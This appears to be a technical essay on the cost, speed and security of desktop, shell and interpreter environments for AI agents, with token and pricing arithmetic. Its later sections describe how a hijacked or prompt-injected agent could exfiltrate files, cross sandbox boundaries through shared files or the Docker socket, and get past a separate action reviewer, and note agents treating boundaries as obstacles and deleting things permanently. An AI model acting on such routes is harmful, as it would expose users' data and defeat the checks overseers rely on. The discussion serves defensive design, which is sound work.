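In OpenComputer, agents passed slightly more tasks through a desktop than through a shell but took much longer. Whether the desktop was worth it depends on what the extra steps cost. Two short formulas give a rough answer:

**Cost** = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + running time × hourly rate of the environment

**Time** = start-up + steps × (model time + action time + waiting time)

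Input tokens cover everything the model reads, including images, and output tokens cover everything it writes. Waiting time is how long the harness pauses for a page to load, a program to respond or a person to approve an action. The environment usually keeps running while the model generates its next step, so a slow model also increases the cost of running the machine.

### Why repeated history matters

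A model keeps no state between calls, so each request has to include the history of the task so far. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, the model reads *s* tokens of history after the first step, 2*s* after the second and *ns* after the last. The total is *s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or *s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Suppose a desktop agent takes 20 screenshots of 1,500 tokens each, and a shell agent does the same job with five results of 500 tokens each. If every model call resends all the earlier results, the desktop agent sends 1,500 × 210 = 315,000 input tokens and the shell agent sends 500 × 15 = 7,500. The screenshots contain 12 times as many tokens as the shell results, but resending them raises the ratio to 42. If mistakes meant the desktop agent needed 40 screenshots, it would send 1,230,000 tokens, almost four times as many.

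The figure of 1,500 is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude divides a picture into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each square as one token, including partial squares at the edges. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, for GPT-6 Astra, multiplies their number by 1.2. The table applies these rules to common screen sizes and to the 1330 by 864 picture from the invoice example. The OpenAI figures use the "original" level of detail, which the company recommends for computer use.

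| Picture | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 768 | 1,036 tokens | 922 tokens |
| 1280 × 720 | 1,196 | 1,104 |
| 1330 × 864 | 1,488 | 1,361 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | 2,448 |
| 3840 × 2160 | 4,784, after shrinking | 9,792 |

Every request also includes a description of the available tools. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists about 4,500 tokens for desktop control and 6,600 for the browser tool. A shell's description takes 611 tokens on Opus 5.5, including the general instructions for using tools.

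A web page's text can cost more to process than a screenshot of the page. Anthropic estimates that an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens of text, roughly twice as many as a 1280 by 720 screenshot uses, although the screenshot shows only the part of the page that fits on the screen.

### Caching and dropping old screenshots

With *prompt caching*, the AI company stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges much less when the next request begins the same way. Opus 5.5 normally costs $4 per million input tokens. Storing a million tokens for five minutes costs $5, and each later reading costs $0.20. If the harness waits longer than five minutes, for example for a person to approve an action, the history has to be stored again at the same price. Storage for an hour costs $8 per million tokens.

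A developer can also delete old screenshots from the history. The table shows what the screenshots alone would cost with Opus 5.5, at 1,500 tokens each. The last row assumes the harness keeps only the latest three and gets no benefit from caching.

| Method | 20 screenshots | 200 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Resend everything at full price | $1.26 | $120.60 |
| Resend everything, with caching | $0.21 | $7.47 |
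| Keep the latest three, without caching | $0.34 | $3.58 |

Caching is better for the short task, but deletion becomes cheaper after about 70 screenshots. Deleting a screenshot interferes with caching because it changes the beginning of the prompt, which then no longer matches the stored copy. For older models, Anthropic suggests deleting screenshots in batches, for example every 25 turns, so that the cache still works between deletions.

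Anthropic advises against deleting screenshots on Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models. Removing a screenshot also invalidates the reasoning Claude produced after it, so Claude may have to continue without it. Anthropic instead recommends smaller screenshots or compaction, which condenses the earlier conversation. With any model, a deleted screenshot may also have contained a number the agent needs later.

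### One spreadsheet, three designs

Suppose a user wants the total of one column in a sales spreadsheet and a chart saved as a picture. With a code interpreter, the agent could write one program to read the column names and another to add the numbers and draw the chart. With a shell, it might find the file, inspect it, write a script, run it and check the result. On a desktop, it would have to open the spreadsheet in LibreOffice, enter a formula, select the column, and click through the dialogs for making and saving a chart.

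The next table gives the assumptions for Opus 5.5. The shell and desktop tool descriptions and the screenshot size (1280 by 720) come from Anthropic's documentation, and the rest is assumed.

| | Interpreter | Shell | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Tokens the model writes in each step | 400 | 250 | 300 |
| Tokens in each result | 300 | 250 | 1,200 |
| Tool description and a 200-token question | 1,200 | 811 | 4,720 |
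| Start-up | 1 second | 1 second | 20 seconds |
| Model time for each request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Action and waiting time for each step | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |

Each design also needs one more request, in which the model writes a 100-token answer. The history includes the model's output, so each desktop step adds a total of 1,500 tokens to it.

The environments come from companies that rent them by time. These are their list prices in late 2026, where a *vCPU* is one virtual processor:

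| Environment | Size | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code interpreter | 1 processor, 5 GB | $0.05, after 1,550 free hours a month |
| OpenAI's code interpreter or shell | 1 GB | $0.09 |
| OpenAI's code interpreter or shell | 64 GB | $5.76 |
| E2B's default shell | 2 vCPUs, 0.5 GB | $0.11 |
| Linux desktop on Daytona | 4 vCPUs, 4 GB (assumed) | $0.27 |
| Windows desktop on Daytona | 4 vCPUs, 4 GB (assumed) | $0.61 |

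A short task can cost more than its share of the hourly price. Anthropic charges for at least five minutes, and if the request includes a file, it charges for the container even when Claude never runs any code. But code execution is free in requests that include a recent version of Anthropic's web search or web fetch tool. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives prices for 20-minute sessions, with eligible sessions billed by the minute and a five-minute minimum. According to E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, the company charges by the second for the processors and memory a customer reserves, even if the sandbox hardly uses them. Daytona also charges by the second. The Windows price assumes that Daytona adds its Windows fee to the normal processor charge.

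With Anthropic's interpreter (ignoring the free hours), E2B's shell and Daytona's Linux desktop, the task works out as follows:

| | Interpreter | Shell | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 5,700 | 12,366 | 414,120 |
| Output tokens | 900 | 1,350 | 6,100 |
| Model cost without caching | $0.041 | $0.076 | $1.778 |
| Model cost with caching | $0.032 | $0.045 | $0.371 |
| Environment cost | $0.004 | $0.001 | $0.012 |
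| **Total without caching** | **$0.045** | **$0.078** | **$1.791** |
| **Total with caching** | **$0.036** | **$0.046** | **$0.384** |
| **Time** | **20 seconds** | **36 seconds** | **165 seconds** |

If every repeated token comes from the cache, as in the caching rows, the desktop costs about eight times as much as the shell, compared with 23 times without caching. Nearly all the money goes to the model, so for this task a developer would save far more by avoiding a few screenshots than by finding a cheaper host.

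Letting the model send several actions at once reduces the number of screenshots and model calls. If the desktop agent performed its 20 actions in groups of four, with a screenshot after each group, it would take only five screenshots and make 15 fewer model calls. Even if each group added 2,000 tokens, the repeated history would fall from 315,000 tokens to 30,000. But the agent would notice mistakes later.

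The choice of model can affect cost as much as the choice of environment. For the same number of tokens, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of this length. With caching, Haiku could do the desktop task for about $0.023, which is less than Opus 5.5 would cost in the interpreter. More than half of that would go to renting the desktop. This estimate assumes that Haiku would succeed in the same 20 steps, which is far from certain on a desktop.

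Real desktop tasks are often slower than this example. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports that an agent using GPT-5 took an average of 891 seconds and cost $0.72 per attempt at an OSWorld task. The median time was lower, at 626 seconds, because delays in reaching the model made some runs very long. At that price, one attempt at each of OSWorld's 361 tasks costs about $260.

Paying for faster output shortens only part of the delay. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the token prices of Opus 5.5 and produces output up to 2.5 times as fast. In the desktop example, this could save at most 63 of the 165 seconds, because it doesn't make LibreOffice open or respond sooner. Anthropic warns that computer use may be too slow for work that a person is directing, and recommends it for background jobs such as gathering information or testing software.

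### What an idle environment costs

In the desktop example, the model accounts for 105 of the 165 seconds, and the rented machine does little during that time. Renting it for those 105 seconds costs less than a cent, but a desktop left running for a day at $0.27 an hour costs $6.39, almost 17 times as much as the whole task with caching. E2B doesn't charge for paused sandboxes. For agents that Anthropic hosts, the $0.08 hourly fee stops while the agent waits for a message or an approval.

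The companies that own the servers also have to deal with idle environments. Suppose a server has 256 GB of memory, keeps 16 GB for its own software and costs $48 a day. Both the reserve and the price are assumptions. If memory were the only limit, the server could hold:

| Environment | Memory for each | Source of the figure | Number that fit | Cost of each per idle day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 5 MB | Assumed, for a small JavaScript program | 48,000 | $0.001 |
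| Container | 50 MB | Measured idle use of an agent's container | 4,800 | $0.01 |
| MicroVM | 515 MB | E2B's default memory plus Firecracker's 3 MB | 466 | $0.10 |
| Desktop | 4 GB | A training system described below | 60 | $0.80 |

The container figure is for memory in use, while the microVM and desktop figures are for memory reserved, so the comparison favors the container. At the measured peak of 200 MB per container, only 1,200 containers would fit.

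Real servers hold fewer containers and microVMs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train and test agents. Its servers have about 1.6 TB of memory on average, and one can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. That is equivalent to roughly 520 containers or 130 microVMs in 256 GB. An agent's sandbox keeps installed software, running services and recently used files in memory between commands, and these can take up far more space than an empty container.

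DeepSeek's processors are easier to share. Each server has about 190 cores and runs 3,200 containers, or roughly 17 per core. This works because most of the agents are waiting for a model to respond at any given moment.

In *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, Carey and Carroll describe how Cloudflare reduces the idle cost by letting isolates hibernate while an agent has nothing to do. Cloudflare also wants agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. If each agent in the example kept a 5 MB isolate all the time and a 50 MB container for a tenth of the time, it would use 10 MB on average, so about 24,000 would fit. Fewer would fit if many agents needed their containers at once.

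For desktops, processors may run out before memory does. *CUA-Universe* (2026), the source of the 4 GB figure, gives each desktop 4 vCPUs, so a server with 128 cores holds 32 desktops, even though the example's memory has room for 60. *MintAct* (2026) uses much larger desktops, with 10 processor cores and 40 GB each, so only six would fit in the same memory.

### Desktops in bulk

Companies and universities run large numbers of desktops to train agents, because a model has to practise many tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OSGym*, report costs for three kinds of rented server:

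| Processor cores | Memory | Desktops on one server | Cost of each desktop per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 192 GB | 36 | $2.10 |
| 96 | 768 GB | 128 | $0.78 |
| 88, an older type | 768 GB | 128 | $0.23 |

The lower costs come mainly from putting more desktops on each server. A desktop needs a lot of processing power when it opens a program but very little while it waits, and desktops rarely peak at the same time. They can therefore share processors on a large server, so memory becomes the limit, and extra memory is much cheaper than extra processors. Qin and colleagues put the cost of 128 desktops at about $300 a day when each has its own server and $30 when 64 share one.

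Each desktop also needs a 24 GB disk image, so 128 full copies would take about 3 TB. OSGym lets the desktops share the original and stores only the parts that each one changes, which saves 88% of the space. It starts all the desktops before training begins and resets them between tasks, because creating a new one for each task would be slow and prone to failure.

OSGym's desktops cost $0.23 a day, about 1/28 as much as the Daytona desktop in the spreadsheet example. This comparison overstates OSGym's advantage, because its desktops share processors and the price excludes the work of managing the servers. A hosted service is still cheaper for occasional use, because the user doesn't pay for a large server that sits idle.

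*CUA-Universe* describes a typical workload of about 10,000 practice runs that last five minutes each. That is 833 hours of desktop time, which would cost $222 at the Daytona rate above and $8 at OSGym's lowest rate. A single 128-core server, with no graphics processor for the desktops, finished the runs in 1.3 to 1.5 days.

Larger projects need far more machines. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports access to nearly 100,000 vCPUs on Alibaba's cloud, enough for tens of thousands of desktops at once. At Daytona's public price, the vCPUs alone would cost about $5,000 an hour, although a customer of that size would presumably pay much less. The *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) reports that running thousands of desktops, rather than the model, is the main bottleneck in collecting training data.

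Slow desktops can also waste expensive graphics processors, or GPUs. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), one training run used 192 GPUs and a pool of 2,000 desktops for about five days. The part of the system that updates the model spent much of its time waiting for practice runs to finish. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s at Daytona's lowest price, they would cost about $436 an hour. The desktops would cost $19 to $175 an hour at OSGym's prices. A developer could therefore lose money by saving on desktops if this left the GPUs idle for longer.

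Long tasks make such delays worse. Some runs in *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) lasted more than 40 minutes, so its training system learns from completed runs without waiting for the slowest ones.

### When the cheaper design costs more

A shell costs less per attempt than a desktop, but a person may have to finish the work if the attempt fails. The expected cost of a task is the cost of the attempt plus the failure rate multiplied by the cost of finishing by hand. If we assume that finishing takes someone ten minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $5, excluding the time needed to notice the failure. With caching, the desktop attempt in the spreadsheet example costs about $0.34 more than the shell attempt, so the desktop is cheaper overall if it reduces the failure rate by more than about 7 percentage points.

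In OpenComputer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 27.0% of the tasks through the desktop and 32.8% through the shell. If those rates applied to tasks that cost as much as the spreadsheet example, the expected cost would be about the same, at $1.73 with the desktop and $1.69 with the shell. If a person needed 20 minutes to finish a failed task, the desktop would be cheaper, at $3.08 versus $3.33. For the spreadsheet itself, the shell is probably still the better choice, because adding up a column and drawing a chart are easy in Python.

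The same calculation can favour a more expensive model or a larger container. A smaller container saves very little if the interpreter runs out of memory halfway through a big file and someone has to start again.

A shell agent can also use more tokens than a desktop agent if it prints large files. Anthropic estimates that a 100 KB documentation page contains about 25,000 tokens. If the agent prints a file of that size in the first of five steps, the harness sends it to the model five times. Without caching, this adds $0.50, which is more than the whole desktop task costs with caching. Limiting the output of each command prevents most of this expense.

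A person's time can cost more than the computer's. At $30 an hour, a 30-second approval costs $0.25, more than the price of five shell runs with caching. If the user waits for the result, the desktop's extra 129 seconds cost about $1.08, nearly three times the price of the desktop run itself. The same delay costs almost nothing if the agent works overnight.

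## Designs that combine the three

An agent rarely needs its most powerful environment for a whole task. To repair the calendar program, it needs Linux to install libraries and run tests, but it can read and edit the code in a much lighter environment. Developers can send each action to the lightest environment that can run it. They can also let a desktop agent run commands, so that it clicks less. If they keep the harness and its passwords outside the sandbox, the sandbox holds less worth stealing and doesn't have to start until the agent needs it.

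### Cloudflare's shared workspace

On 3 August, Cloudflare's *Preview* (2026) announced an early version of @cloudflare/computer, a free package. The package gives each agent a *workspace*, a set of files in a database, and lets the agent run commands on those files in an isolate or a Linux container.

The isolate has no real shell, so a program called just-bash reads each shell command and carries it out in JavaScript. The agent can search every file for "February" with *grep*, for example, without a running Linux machine. According to *How Cloudflare Computer runs code for AI agents*, a developer's study of the code, these commands work directly on the database.

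Ordinary Linux programs are written for a normal disk, so the container keeps a second copy of the files. Before each command, Cloudflare's software sends the container any changes in the workspace, and afterwards it copies the container's changes back. It splits files into half-megabyte pieces and sends only the ones missing on the other side. If the container crashes, the software rebuilds the copy from the workspace, though changes from the interrupted command may be lost.

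The developer writes a short description of each environment, and the model chooses one by naming it in the request. Carey and Carroll, for example, describe the container as useful "when a task needs more than file manipulation". In the calendar repair, the agent could download the project with the workspace's own Git tool, correct the leap-year rule in the isolate, and start the container only for *npm install* and *npm test*.

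Cloudflare aims for agents to do less than 10% of their work in a container, but it hasn't published a measurement of the actual share or defined "work". If it counts commands, a ten-minute test run counts the same as a search that takes a few milliseconds, so Cloudflare could meet the target while containers still use most of the computing time. Carey and Carroll say that leading models were very good at choosing the right environment in their tests, but they give no figures.

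In April, Cloudflare had written that agents acting as developers "will often need a full computer". To meet the new goal for such agents, Cloudflare would have to move much of their work into isolates. Carey and Carroll say some agents already build and test JavaScript applications in isolates.

The shared workspace also slows some of the work that needs a container. In Cloudflare's benchmarks, creating a Git repository was faster in the workspace than on the container's own disk, but reading or copying a 64 MB file took 30 to 40 times as long. Installing a project's 854 packages took 124.7 seconds instead of 63.9. Cloudflare says the workspace package is not yet suitable for production and recommends it for small projects, partly because the container holds its copy of the files in memory.

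### Commands for a desktop agent

*CUA-Universe*, published in September 2026, tested what desktop agents gain from commands by giving six models the same 244 OSWorld tasks, first with only the screen, mouse and keyboard, then with a list of commands for each application as well. One model was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers had trained on 4,923 successful practice runs using both methods.

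| Model | Solved with the screen alone | Solved with commands added | Net change in tasks solved | Mean steps | Mean tokens, thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | +3 | 14.7 → 19.0 | 595 → 550 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | +8 | 28.4 → 27.7 | 188 → 216 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | +2 | 27.2 → 28.9 | 225 → 277 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | +7 | 34.8 → 42.1 | 326 → 408 |
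| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | +7 | 58.6 → 54.1 | 522 → 596 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 23.4% | 40.2% | +41 | 39.6 → 28.6 | 326 → 287 |

Only the trained model gained a lot. Five of the models gained at most eight tasks, few enough that chance could explain the difference, and four of those five also used more tokens.

Commands reduced the trained model's steps by 28% and its tokens by 12% over all 244 tasks. The paper's summary gives larger reductions, 57% and 44%, which cover only the tasks the model solved both with and without commands.

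For two models, the totals also disagree with the paper's results for individual applications. Those results add up to a gain of 36 tasks for the trained model, not 41, and a loss of 17 for EvoCUA-8B, not a gain of 7. The trained model's gain is large either way, but it's unclear whether commands helped EvoCUA-8B.

Training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by less than two points when the model had only the screen, so it seems to have learned mainly how to use the commands. What it learned was also specific to the programs it trained on. When the researchers trained it only on applications that weren't in the test, its score with commands rose by just 3.2 points. Such training might therefore do little to help an agent use an unfamiliar accounting program.

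These agents had prepared commands, such as one that sets a spreadsheet cell, instead of an open shell, so the results don't show how much a shell would have added.

A strong model may also stop using the screen. On another 160 tasks, which the researchers designed to need both commands and the screen, GPT-5.5 used only commands and still got the highest score. A developer with such a model might be paying for a desktop that the agent hardly uses.

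### An agent that writes code, judged by users

Benchmarks may overstate the value of adding code to a desktop agent. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines. The person who set the task then watched recordings of both, chose the better agent and judged whether each had succeeded.

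CoAct-1 was the only one of the 12 agents that could write code as well as use the screen. It had solved 60.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct and ranked it fifth. The two top-ranked agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used only the screen and succeeded about 52% of the time.

CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as debugging. On everyday tasks, it often wrote code where clicking would have been better. When the code failed, nothing on the screen showed it. Mistakes that don't show on the screen are also harder for a supervisor to catch.

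The comparison is weak evidence against mixed agents in general. It includes only one, CoAct-1, whose true success rate could easily be nine points higher or lower because it received just 110 votes. CoAct-1 also used a different model from the two leaders, and all of these models are now old. Still, like the CUA-Universe results, the comparison suggests that an agent has to learn when to use its extra tools.

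### Keeping the harness outside

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran the harness, the record of the session and Claude's code in one container. When the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why, an engineer had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data. The container also held passwords, which an attacker who hijacked Claude could have used to start new sessions without restrictions.

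Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now sends the container a command and gets text back, as it would with any other tool. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude, which can request a new container. The session record is stored separately, so a new harness can take over if one crashes.

The separation shortened the wait for Claude's first word, because many sessions don't need a container immediately and some never need one. The median wait fell by about 60%, and the wait for the slowest 5% of sessions fell by more than 90%.

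Passwords for most outside services stay in a vault that the sandbox can't reach, and a proxy uses them for Claude. For Git, Anthropic uses a token (a kind of password) to download the project, then sets up the connection so that Claude can upload changes without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is kept afterward. If the token were stored in Git's ordinary settings inside the sandbox, a program there could read it.

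OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same separation, with approvals, billing and audit logs outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent then can't approve its own requests or erase the record of what it did. OpenAI says putting the harness inside the sandbox is convenient for prototypes.

### Mixing up two environments

Anthropic started with a single container partly because earlier models couldn't manage several environments, and it still considers managing several harder than working in one shell. A model may look for a file in the wrong environment or call a program that exists only in another.

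A developer can also create a second environment without noticing. Anthropic warns that its current web search and web fetch tools turn on code execution automatically. If the application already has its own shell, Claude has two places to run code, each with separate files.

Cloudflare's shared workspace prevents the confusion over files but not over programs. If the agent installs an image converter in the container, a command that uses it will still fail in the isolate. The package also has a third environment, which uses the same function as the other two but takes a JavaScript module instead of a shell command.

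A desktop agent that can also run commands can end up acting on an outdated screen. If a command changes a spreadsheet that is already open in LibreOffice, the window may still show the old numbers. The agent might then repeat the change, or save the old version over the new one. CUA-Universe includes software that refreshes the window after such a change.

### Files that join two boundaries

A shared file system can let an attacker in one environment use the permissions of another. Suppose only Cloudflare's container is allowed to download packages, but the JavaScript environment is allowed to publish code on GitHub. A hostile package could alter one of the project's scripts during installation, and the software would copy the altered script back to the workspace. If the agent later ran that script in the JavaScript environment, the attacker could publish any code on GitHub without having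 to break out of either environment.

Data can also leak from the isolate to the container. The software updates the container's files before each command, so a confidential document meant only for the isolate ends up in the container too, where any program with network access could send it out. The developer therefore has to judge the two environments together, considering everything that either one can reach.

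Some shared files give direct control over the host. OpenAI warns developers not to share the Docker socket with a desktop container. Programs use this file to send commands to Docker, so an agent with access to it could start a container that can read the host's disk.

OpenAI advises sharing only the files a task needs and reviewing the results before they leave the sandbox. A developer could also give each environment its own folder and copy individual files between folders, but this loses much of the convenience of a shared workspace.

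Sharing files can damage them even without an attack. In Cloudflare's design, if an application and the container change the same file at the same time, the later write replaces the earlier one. If one side has replaced a folder with a file, the software can delete the other side's whole folder.

### The powers of both agents

*CUA-Universe* defines the mixed agent's actions as everything it can do through the screen and everything it can do by command. This combination is also the most serious security problem with such agents. A hijacked agent could use its shell to pack a thousand private files into one archive, then send it from a signed-in mailbox. The shell might also let it copy the browser's session cookies, which an attacker could use from another computer.

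A fixed list of commands gives an agent less power than a shell does, but the developer has to check every command on it. For example, CUA-Universe's list for Godot, a program for making games, includes commands that run scripts, and a script may be able to do nearly anything.

The safer alternative is to use two agents in separate environments. One could read invoices on a desktop and return only the supplier's name and the amount. An ordinary program could check these before passing them to a second agent with a shell. A malicious invoice could still produce a wrong amount, but an attacker would struggle to fit instructions into two short fields. This design doesn't suit work that constantly switches between the screen and the shell, such as correcting the layout of a web page.

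### Who decides on a stronger environment

When two environments give access to the same data and networks, the model can reasonably choose between them, because it has information about what the next step requires and a wrong choice usually only wastes time. Guidance seems to help. When CUA-Universe gave Kimi K2.5 hints about which operations suited commands and which suited the screen, the share of good runs rose from 44% to 51% and the average cost fell from $0.31 to $0.26.

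If the stronger environment gives the agent more access, the agent's own model shouldn't make the final decision to use it. A hijacked agent would choose whatever the attacker wanted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that even an honest agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle. Codex's optional reviewer is therefore a separate model whose only job is to review.

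In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three.

The high approval rate is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In tests with planted dangers, the reviewer refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection and 90.3% of those in which the agent had gone too far on its own, for example by deleting something permanently.

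A test that Anthropic commissioned found more failures. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. But Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it, and they say it can't guarantee security.

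A *fixed rule* applies the same way every time, and text on a web page cannot create an exception to it. OpenAI says its settings keep its employees' Codex agents inside a sandbox and require approval for unfamiliar websites. Microsoft presents a design in which a conventional program without a shell directs the work and sends the dangerous parts to a sandbox.

Rules work well for setting an upper limit on what an agent can do but poorly for judging individual commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI, like many Claude Code users, allowed every command beginning with "python". One Codex user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second, unrestricted Codex.

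A *person* may know things that neither a rule nor a model can detect, such as that a database called "test" holds real customer records, and can take responsibility for the decision. But people miss most of the dangerous commands when they have to approve hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automatic classifier. The classifier may not explain the whole difference, because people who choose manual approval may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions for important changes to live systems.

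It seems best to set the upper limit by rule, let the model choose freely below it, and send routine exceptions to a separate reviewer. A person then has few enough requests to read properly. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, three reached the user, instead of the 720 that would have needed manual approval. But the user would not see any of the 713 requests that the reviewer approved, even if one was dangerous, so irreversible actions should go to a person even when the reviewer sees no problem.
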